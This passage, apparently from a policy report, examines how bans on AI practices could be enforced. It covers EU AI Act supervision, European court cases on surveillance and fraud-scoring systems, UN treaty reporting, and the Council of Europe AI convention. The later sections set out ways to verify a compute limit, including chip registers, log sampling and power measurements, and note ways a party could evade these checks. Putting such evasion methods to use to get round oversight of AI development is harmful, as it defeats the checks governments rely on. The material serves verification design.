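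The clearest official sign of enforcement comes from Denmark, where the agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first supervision of banned AI practices, with telemarketing among the sectors it checked (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). A completed check does not establish that anyone broke the law. By early December 2026, no authority was publicly known to have imposed a fine under Article 5, and there was no official count of complaints. National authorities must report to the Commission each year on the banned practices they find and the measures they take, so better figures should follow.

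EU actions cited as enforcement of its AI bans were often taken under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission used this act in January 2026 to open an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool. The Commission also used it to send questions to Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on 2 December, the day the two new bans took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission was still collecting comments on draft guidelines for those bans, with a deadline of 8 January 2027.

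The two new bans will require more technical work to enforce than the older ones. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note, a company breaks them if it intended its system to be used to produce the forbidden images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain them without much technical effort and the safeguards are inadequate. The system's ability to produce such images is not enough on its own. A user breaks the ban only by using the system to make the forbidden material. To apply the second test for companies, an authority has to try to get past the safeguards itself and judge whether they meet the state of the art. A capability prohibition would require many of the same skills.

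The lack of recorded breaches has already affected policy. Many respondents to a European Commission consultation wanted the ban on emotion recognition extended, for example to migration control. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that regulating such systems as high-risk was insufficient. Its review had included a search of a database of 3,791 AI incidents, drawn mostly from press reports. Such a database can't contain breaches that no victim or journalist has noticed, so a lack of incidents is weak evidence that a secret practice is rare.

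### Suing without a known victim

Courts dealt with this kind of problem before the AI Act, usually under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A Dutch case shows how organisations can sue on behalf of people who don't know that a system has examined them.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for welfare and tax fraud. SyRI could combine up to 17 categories of data, including people's work, housing, debts and benefits, and flag those who seemed worth investigating. The government deployed it in poorer neighbourhoods and kept the risk model secret. The law did not require anyone to tell residents that the system had processed their data. A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them.

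On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8. It accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim, but found the rules too opaque to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The ruling did not depend on proof that the model had wrongly flagged a particular person. The state had disclosed too little for anyone to check the model, and the court held this against the state. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. In 2024, however, parliament adopted a wider law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

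A court needs much less access than an inspector if it treats unexplained secrecy as a reason to rule against the government. The government can keep its model secret, but it then risks losing the right to use it. An agreement could apply the same rule to social scoring by requiring any authority that rates people to show how the rating works, and treating a refusal as evidence of a breach.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Police cameras had scanned passers-by in Cardiff in December 2017 and people near an arms fair in March 2018, comparing their faces with a list of wanted people. Bridges was not on the list, and the system would have deleted his data almost at once. He could sue because the police had used the cameras openly and did not dispute that the cameras had probably captured his face.

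The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled for him in August 2020 on three grounds. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The police had not properly assessed the risks to people's data. They also had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software treated people differently by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The court held that a public authority must investigate possible bias before using such a system, even if the supplier withholds information as a trade secret. It did not find that this software was biased.

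The court rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. South Wales Police rewrote their policies and later resumed using live facial recognition. They could do so because a ruling that safeguards are inadequate lets the government improve them and carry on. A use ban removes that option, but the claimant then has to prove that the authority engaged in the forbidden practice.

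### Secret surveillance and security exclusions

Roman Zakharov, a St Petersburg publisher who campaigned for press freedom, had a harder task than the SyRI coalition or Bridges, neither of whom had to prove that a secret system existed. Russian law required mobile phone operators to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. Zakharov complained that this violated his privacy, but the Russian courts rejected his claim because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his conversations.

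He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the Convention. In December 2015 its Grand Chamber ruled in his favour and settled when a person can challenge secret surveillance without proving they were a target. The judges first ask whether the law could affect the person, either because they belong to a group it targets or because it covers everyone who uses a service. They then ask whether the national courts offer an effective remedy to people who suspect surveillance. If not, the mere existence of the law counts as an interference with their rights. If so, applicants must show that their situation puts them at risk of surveillance, but not that anyone actually spied on them.

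Zakharov met the test, since the law covered every mobile phone user and Russia offered no effective remedy. The judges then reviewed the law's safeguards and found that the security service could bypass the authorisation procedure because it had direct access to the networks, that Russian judges did not examine surveillance requests thoroughly, and that the people under surveillance generally never learned of it. These defects violated Article 8.

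The test can give someone standing, the right to bring a case, without revealing any secret operation, so it can't establish whether an operation took place. The Strasbourg judges found that Russian law left room for abuse without finding that anyone had listened to Zakharov. If an agreement banned AI mass surveillance and relied on this test alone, a government with good laws on paper could secretly break the ban and still pass the test.

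The AI Act limits national-security uses less than the Convention does. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence service that built a face database from the internet solely for these purposes would not breach Article 5, and a market surveillance authority would have no power to investigate. A system that the police also use for ordinary crime stays within the Act. But an agency holds the evidence of how it uses its system, and outsiders will have trouble disputing its account. The Convention has no such general exclusion. It lets governments restrict privacy for national security, but they must justify the restriction if someone brings a case.

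### When the state ignores the court

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison. The police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week after the journey. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration. Glukhin said that the police had used facial recognition, first to identify him from the pictures and then to locate him through the metro's cameras. He had no document to prove it, since Russian law did not require the police to record such uses or let him see any record.

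In July 2023 the Strasbourg court accepted his account, citing the speed of the identification, public reports of similar cases and the government's failure to explicitly deny the claim or offer another explanation. It found that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression, and ordered it to pay him €9,800 plus legal costs. As in the SyRI case, the judges did not let the government benefit from withholding evidence. This is probably the most useful part of the judgment for anyone writing rules of proof for a use ban.

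The ruling had little effect on Russia. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The court could still judge events up to September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the Convention, but Russia had adopted a law against carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022. The Council's member governments supervise compliance with judgments and can apply political pressure, but they can't seize the cameras or the money.

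The Dutch government, by contrast, stopped using SyRI after a single ruling from a lower court. The legal reasoning in the two cases is similar, but only the Dutch government obeys its judges. Complaints and courts therefore work best against governments that need the least outside supervision. An agreement that covers states like Russia has to provide for some response from the other parties when a state ignores a judgment. Otherwise, its use bans will have no practical force there.

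### When the company is abroad

A private company can also put itself beyond regulators' reach. Clearview AI, based in New York, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. Privacy groups and individuals complained to European data protection authorities, which found that the company had broken the GDPR. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the order to stop, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing these fines to a total of €95.7 million.

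There is no public record that Clearview has paid any of it. The company argued that it had no office or customers in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. In October 2025, Noyb, a Vienna privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, saying that Clearview had ignored the authorities. The Dutch authority had earlier said it was examining whether it could hold the directors personally liable. Criminal charges could at least make it risky for managers to travel to Europe.

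Britain's regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal held in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. An appeal tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. A company can thus spend years contesting a regulator's jurisdiction while its database remains in use.

Sweden had more success by acting against a user. In 2021 its data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview unlawfully. The same approach would help the call-centre worker. MorphCast, a company that sells emotion recognition software, moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area after the EU ban, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. The AI Act still applies to foreign providers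 when people in the EU use their systems' output, but collecting a fine in California is harder than ordering an employer in the EU to switch the software off.

The later Clearview fines involved no such user in the EU. They penalised an American company for collecting Europeans' photographs for customers elsewhere. American courts generally refuse to enforce fines imposed by foreign governments. The parties to an international agreement could commit to collecting each other's fines for banned uses, or to opening their own case against a company on their territory when another party's regulator has found a breach. The EU can't impose either duty on the United States through its own legislation.

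## Supervising use bans through state reports

Courts and regulators take up one employer or welfare office at a time, and somebody usually has to bring them the case. Human rights treaties add periodic reporting, in which a government regularly describes to an international body how it is carrying out the treaty. Nobody has to prove harm to start the process, and no inspector enters the country. But the government is reporting on itself, so the value of its report depends on whether anyone else can contradict it.

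### How a UN review works

Each of the nine core UN human rights treaties has a committee of independent experts that reviews these reports. Parties to the Convention against Torture owe a first report within a year of joining and another every four years. They elect the ten members of the Committee against Torture, who do not represent their governments.

Suppose a treaty of the same type banned social scoring. A government might report that its law forbids the practice and that no court has found a breach. A charity for benefit claimants could then send the committee a counter-report, usually called a shadow report, attaching the tender documents for the scoring software and letters cutting people's benefits. The committee would use both accounts to draw up written questions, such as which agencies rate claimants and what happens to people with low ratings. Officials would answer in writing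 and then in person, at a public meeting in Geneva that typically lasts about six hours over two days. Afterwards the committee would publish its criticisms and recommendations, and ask for an update on a few urgent recommendations within one to three years. The government would have to address the rest in its next report.

The recommendations do not bind the government, and the committee can't fine it or order it to switch anything off. In an ordinary review the experts never see the welfare office or its computers, although a separate torture-prevention treaty provides for visits to prisons. They can ask a senior official a precise question in public, but they often know what to ask only because the charity told them.

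### Late reports and a shortage of cash

Many governments report late or not at all. In the late 2010s, the UN counted fewer than one state in five as fully up to date with its reports. A UN (2023) document for the Human Rights Council refers readers to the UN's published lists of late and missing reports. A state on those lists faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

The committees would struggle to keep up if every report arrived on time. *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by the International Service for Human Rights, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and about 20 other organisations, describes the effects of the UN's cash crisis. Some member states pay their contributions late, and the UN has no reserves to cover the gap. In 2025 the committees had to cancel some sessions and shorten others, and those that visit countries cancelled or postponed trips. Member states then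 cut 18 of the committees' support posts, a 16 per cent reduction from 2025. *At a Crossroads* warns of growing backlogs, without giving totals, and of a further shock in 2027, when financial rules could force the UN to return more than $400 million in unspent cash to its members as credits.

Committees also hear individual complaints against states that have accepted this procedure, and here the shortage is partly due to how the work is budgeted. A formula that the General Assembly adopted in 2014 allows 1.3 hours of meeting time for each registered complaint, but does not count the work done before registration, which averages 6.8 hours per complaint. A thousand new complaints would therefore need 6,800 hours of work, about a year's work for four people, before the experts considered any of them.

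Shadow reporting has suffered too. Since January 2024, NGOs have been unable to brief the committees online during formal sessions, although some committees offer informal workarounds. The UN also confirms session dates so late that people who need visas may not get them in time. Private briefings with the Committee against Torture drew 65 organisations in 2025, compared with 111 in 2023. At the Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty on civil and political rights, civil society participation fell from 220 people to 94 in one year. The barriers to attendance may explain only part of the fall, because cancelled sessions alone would lower these counts. ISHR and its co-signatories are also campaigning for more money, which gives them a reason to stress the barriers.

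The committees' chairs want to put every state on a fixed eight-year calendar, but the UN has not provided the money. Smaller reforms have gone ahead. According to the UN's *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*, the committee on disability rights began testing a faster procedure for small island states and least developed countries in March 2026, scheduling the public meeting as soon as a state's first report arrives.

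A city could buy, use and replace a scoring system within eight years, so an AI agreement would need more frequent reviews or a duty to report new systems between reviews. If the agreement relied on the existing committees, its reports would join their queue. A new committee would need a budget for staff time as well as meetings.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe (2024) adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention, often called the first binding international treaty on AI, is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by the Council's member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, showed 21 signatories in late October 2026 and one ratification, by the EU in May. The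 EU is not a member state of the Council, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. Unless others sign, the three ratifications must come from the 15 member states that have signed, which include Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. If enough of them ratified in mid-December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first reports would not be due until spring 2029.

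Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian press article, suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new domestic rules. Governments may also be wary of the body that would start work once the treaty took effect, since it would interpret the text and might come to expect more of them. The article cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far governments have mainly used it to signal their positions.

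The convention does not prohibit any use of AI. Article 16(4) only requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confirms that each party decides which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them or respond in some other way. A government that examined social scoring, judged it acceptable and kept using it would have met this duty, though it might still break the convention's articles on privacy or equality.

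**Private companies.** Public authorities and companies acting on their behalf must follow the convention. For all other companies, Article 3 lets a party choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. A call-centre worker's protection against emotion recognition could therefore differ between parties even if they all comply with the convention. A committee of PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, regretted this before the convention's adoption and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would lead to progress over time.

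A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, and the convention does not cover national defence. Security activities must still comply with human rights law, so the European Court of Human Rights can hear cases about them. The convention covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, but the government would be the first to judge whether it is. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) expects the exemptions for security and for most private activity to limit the convention's effect.

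Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A company that trained a model past a compute limit and kept it in the laboratory would normally fall outside the convention. A capability prohibition therefore could not rely on the convention's existing reporting duty and would need a further instrument, which the preamble allows for.

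The convention leaves most of the checking to each country. Under Article 14, people whose rights an AI system has violated should have an effective way to complain to national authorities, and enough information to contest decisions that relied substantially on the system. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent oversight body with adequate powers, expertise and money. The drafters accept that such a body may sit inside a government department if it is separate enough from the people it oversees.

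At the international level, governments report to a Conference of the Parties made up of their own representatives. The table compares this arrangement with the one under the torture convention.

| | UN Convention against Torture | AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within one year of joining | Within two years of joining |
| Who receives it | Ten independent experts | Representatives of the parties |
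| Outside evidence | Shadow reports and NGO briefings | Public hearings "where appropriate" |
| What the body can issue | Recommendations to the state under review | Non-binding recommendations on interpreting and applying the treaty |
| Complaints from individuals | Yes, if the state accepts them | None at international level |
| Disputes between parties | International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out | Negotiation or other peaceful means they choose |

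Much depends on rules that the Conference must adopt within a year of the treaty taking effect. These rules could invite shadow reports and require governments to answer questions in public, but the Conference adopts them by consensus, so a single party can block any of this. It is also unclear how often the Conference will meet. Under Article 23, the Council's Secretary General convenes it whenever necessary, and always when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks. According to the explanatory report, however, it can meet only on such a request.

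### Does reporting change what governments do?

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway examined the records of 166 countries over almost forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than those that had not. But after she controlled for other influences, such as war and national wealth, ratification often went with a worse record than expected. Hathaway suggested that when monitoring is weak, a government can join a treaty to display good intentions and so relieve the pressure on it to change.

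Her scores for torture came from the US State Department's annual reports on other countries. If closer scrutiny reveals more abuses, a country's score can get worse while its conduct stays the same. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had also become stricter over the decades, and he built a statistical model to correct for this. With the corrected scores, countries that had ratified the torture convention had better records than those that had not.

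In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons studied the main UN treaties on civil rights, women, torture and children, and tried to separate the effect of ratifying them from countries' reasons for doing so. She found the largest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in such countries have some chance of gaining rights by demanding them, whereas the chance is too small in a stable autocracy and most people in a stable democracy already have those rights.

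Both Hathaway and Simmons mainly studied ratification, which happens once. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, studied the reports that states submit afterwards. When the torture convention was being drafted, some states wanted a powerful committee because "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful", while others resisted. Creamer and Simmons collected original data on states' reports to the Committee against Torture and concluded that the reporting process made torture and inhumane treatment less widespread. As evidence of how this happens, they pointed to shadow reports, press coverage and legislative activity on torture.

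It is possible, though, that the states that report were already different. Imagine a scale of torture from 1 (none) to 5 (widespread), on which reporting states average 2.4 and the others 3.0. If the reporting states would have averaged 2.6 anyway, the gap breaks down like this:

observed gap (0.6) = effect of reporting (0.2) + difference that existed anyway (0.4)

Researchers have to estimate the 2.6 because nobody can observe it. There is good reason to think that states that report differ in other ways from states that don't. In *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), Creamer and Simmons found that whether a state submitted its reports to the Committee against Torture depended heavily on its neighbours' habits, its own commitment to human rights and its administrative capacity. More democratic governments also wrote better reports. These differences would make reporting look more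 effective than it is. The bias can also run the other way, because a government with a bad record may join a treaty to deflect criticism, which would make the treaty look useless or harmful.

Researchers can compare a country with its own past, or look for something that affects ratification but not torture. Simmons, for example, used the difficulty of each country's procedure for approving treaties. But if a new government decides to stop torture and starts sending reports for the same reason, its record will improve just after the reports begin, and researchers will struggle to separate the effect of the reports from the effect of the government's decision. The later studies weaken the claim that reporting is useless, but they don't give a reliable figure for how much it helps, and none of them measured compliance with an AI ban.

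### Where courts and the press are not free

Creamer and Simmons propose that reporting works by giving people inside a country information they can use against their government. In a 2020 article they described four mechanisms: officials come to accept the treaty's norms, governments learn how to carry out the treaty, domestic groups mobilise around the review, and the committee's work clarifies the law. They documented all four across several treaties, but we cannot infer from newspaper coverage of a review how much the review reduced abuse.

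If a committee found that a city's welfare rating was a social score, other people could use that authoritative finding to enforce the ban. A newspaper could report it, an opposition politician could question the minister about it, and a lawyer could quote it in court. The city might then drop the rating to end the pressure.

A government that controls the press and the courts can block each of these steps. It may have closed the charity that would have written the shadow report, or the charity's staff may fear punishment for contacting Geneva. ISHR describes this fear as acute in many countries. Organisations loyal to the government can send the committee flattering reports instead. In a 2005 statistical study, the political scientist Eric Neumayer found that ratification was more likely to bring improvement in countries that were more democratic and whose citizens took part more in international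 NGOs. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, ratification had no effect or was associated with more abuse.

A government can learn from compiling its own report even without a free press. A ministry that has to list every system used to rate citizens may discover that a city bought one without telling it. This helps a government that wants to comply, but it does little about a security service whose systems the government leaves out of the report.

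Even in open countries, an NGO will have little to put in a shadow report if claimants don't know that a score exists. The agreement could partly make up for this by requiring each government to list the AI systems its public bodies use, the suppliers, the number of complaints and their outcomes, and how many systems it has withheld on security grounds. Exiles, foreign journalists and the suppliers' staff could compare the list with what they know. A government can still lie, but a false entry is easier to expose than a general assurance that it respects the ban.

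## Verifying a limit on training compute

Proposals for a compute limit depend on counting chips and measuring what they do, because hardly anyone outside a data centre can dispute a government's report that the centre spent last month answering users' questions rather than training a model. By contrast, someone claiming welfare may be able to contradict what her government reports about its welfare software.

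Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote such a limit into a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects powerful AI built under present conditions to kill everyone. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

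| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report beforehand; needs approval and may be monitored |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Banned |

Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses, and they chose low ones. The ban starts at about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. Many of those models are free to download and cannot be recalled, so the draft limits how much further training anyone may give them.

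The draft presumes that anyone who carries out an unauthorised training run above the limit is aiming at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove why the model was trained. But the Technical Body could approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Someone would then have to check that a run approved for medicine really was medical, which brings back the arguments about purpose that a compute limit is supposed to avoid.

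### Declaring and counting chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster, or linked group of chips, more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. The country would give the Technical Body a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would need permission to move any of them. A broken chip would count as working until the Technical Body certified its destruction.

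Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster that small needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Its owner could cross the reporting threshold unnoticed but would struggle to reach the banned level. Few private individuals own that many chips, so the rule would not affect most hobbyists.

The 120-day deadline doesn't fit the draft's timetable for finding chips. Under that timetable, monitoring begins on the first day at clusters above 10,000 chips, by day 10 at those above 1,000 and by day 100 at those above 100, but the smallest clusters are allowed two years. A government could therefore miss the deadline in good faith, and the other parties would have to decide whether it was slow or hiding something.

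Inspectors already do this kind of counting for exported chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the US government could introduce within about a year. On a site visit, inspectors compare the owner's paperwork with the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. They should also check that the equipment works, because US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had deceived an inspection with dummy servers.

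Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective but intrusive and expensive, and suggest reserving them for risky exports and suspicious cases. For routine checks they propose timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay gives a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server that sent the query. That may be enough to show that the chip has not left the country, but not to show which building it is in.

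They rate this method highly too. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart is more cautious, because the security of current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from faking the answer. The two assessments concern different opponents. An export check is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive, but a treaty check has to work against a government with an intelligence service.

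### Tracking new chips

A register of existing chips would soon be out of date if new ones could disappear on the way from the factory. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly until it is installed at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Monitoring chip production is feasible because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors in them. Three companies produce the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so its factories would need inspectors too. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the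 United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join. Even between parties, a sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a country that bought enough equipment for a factory and then withdrew could keep making chips for much longer.

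Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, stopping new chips from escaping the system, and finding chips that are already hidden. They consider the problem of new chips solvable today, since governments could if necessary halt production at the few relevant factories. Their argument is convincing on technical feasibility, but, as they acknowledge, it leaves out what a halt would cost and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Tracking new chips also would not cover those already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

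### Recording what the chips do

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can work out how quickly it could break the limit:

compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An inspector who visited every three months could miss an entire training run of 10^24 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation (the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice), 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. A thousand chips need about 29 days. The appendix to MIRI's draft gives shorter times, 1.2 and 11.7 days, because it assumes 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that the H100 processes twice as fast.

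Compute accounting uses the same formula. Inspectors compare the computation the chips could have performed with the work their owner reports. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. If the owner says all of it was used for *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer questions, inspectors must account for at least nine-tenths of the total to rule out a prohibited run. At a site with 100,000 chips, they must account for 99 per cent.

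Inspectors can't be that precise from a chip count alone. If the chips ran at 50 per cent utilisation instead of the assumed 40, they did a quarter more work than the inspectors calculated, enough at the larger site for about 25 prohibited runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the American research institute RAND, lists this among the open technical problems. Inspectors would need to predict the best utilisation a given workload could achieve on a given cluster, and how much power it should draw.

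MIRI's draft therefore adds other sources of information. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the owner would show the Technical Body the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. All declared sites would be monitored continuously. If the Technical Body could not tell what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off.

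The draft also allows physical restrictions. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so slow cables between them would permit inference but prevent large training runs. Better methods of training across slow connections would weaken this safeguard, and the draft would ban research into some of them.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
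|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | How many chips there are, of what type, and whether they are on | What a running chip is calculating |
| Tamper-proof cameras | Whether anyone moved or opened equipment between visits | What a running chip is calculating |
| Power and heat measurements | How hard the chips worked, and possibly whether they were training | Which model they ran |
| Network measurements | How much data passed between chips, or the data itself | Whether the data match the declared work, until someone checks |
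| Mechanisms built into chips | Which code and model ran | Whether someone has tampered with the chip |
| Re-running logged work | Whether the work in the log produces the result in the log | Work that is missing from the log |

On-chip mechanisms could in theory reveal the most. Some versions would also let the Executive Council disable chips remotely, so whoever controlled the mechanism could shut down another country's computers. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any remote shutdown.

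### Checking the record

A log is useful only if its owner can't rewrite it after learning what inspectors want to see. The usual solution is for the owner to divide the log into short segments and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the segment. Inspectors then pick segments at random and repeat the calculations on separate computers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposes a system of this kind, in which devices called network taps copy the traffic at the data centre and the calculations are repeated on computers with no outside connection.

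If a share f of the segments is false and inspectors re-run n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of segments are false, re-running 300 chosen at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300). The chance is almost the same whether the log has 300,000 segments or 30 million. The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment and that the log covers every chip. Re-runs cannot reveal what a chip did if the owner left it out of the log.

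The share that inspectors need to worry about depends on the site's size. The table assumes that someone hides a run of 10^24 FLOP in one month's log.

| Chips at the site | Share of the log taken up by the hidden run | Re-runs needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 per cent | About 30 |
| 100,000 | 1 per cent | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 |

Even 3,000 re-runs are a small job for a site with a million chips. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because if inspectors draw their sample at the end of the month, a three-day run may have finished weeks earlier and its owner may already have copied the model. Sampling can still deter a government that fears the consequences of being caught. To stop a run in progress, inspectors need to see the log within hours or have cameras and power meters that alert them.

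Honest re-runs can also give slightly different answers, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Inspectors could accept small differences, but a cheat might exploit that tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) instead aims to make the results match exactly. If exact matching slowed ordinary work too much, owners would have another reason to keep their chips out of declared sites.

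The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe also applies to the computers used for re-runs, because they would hold valuable models and private data. One solution is to let inspectors learn only whether a result matches.

### What inspectors could use today

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The researchers think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. They say the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until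 engineers make substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart divide the methods similarly. Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately. Secure chips need more development, and so do methods of telling training from inference when the owner is trying to mislead. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by Ben Harack at Oxford, covers much of the same ground and also sets out two approaches to verifiable confidential computing, which means proving what a computer ran without revealing the contents. Baker and colleagues place confidential computing in their on-chip layer, among the technologies whose security problems remain unsolved. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, all three reports include inspectors, cameras, on-chip and off-chip monitoring, and whistleblowers, and only Harack's leaves out re-running declared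 work.

The agreement between these reports is encouraging, but their findings may not apply fully to MIRI's limit. Baker and colleagues studied rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Running 2,000 chips for two months would use about four times MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a much smaller project could break it. The personnel layers may also be less independent than they look, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

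Several groups began building the missing technology in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps and re-runs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a working research cluster, where a government-funded team will try to defeat it. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, that team writes its own test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. Before testing began, the two sides agreed on rules for publishing the results, including failures. Both sources are the companies' own accounts of unfinished work and contain no results.

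Other projects focus on a single method. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current that H200 chips draw during training, inference and other work. In some recordings, the experimenters hid training inside declared inference, the case that would matter most to an inspector. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also tries to identify workloads from physical signals.

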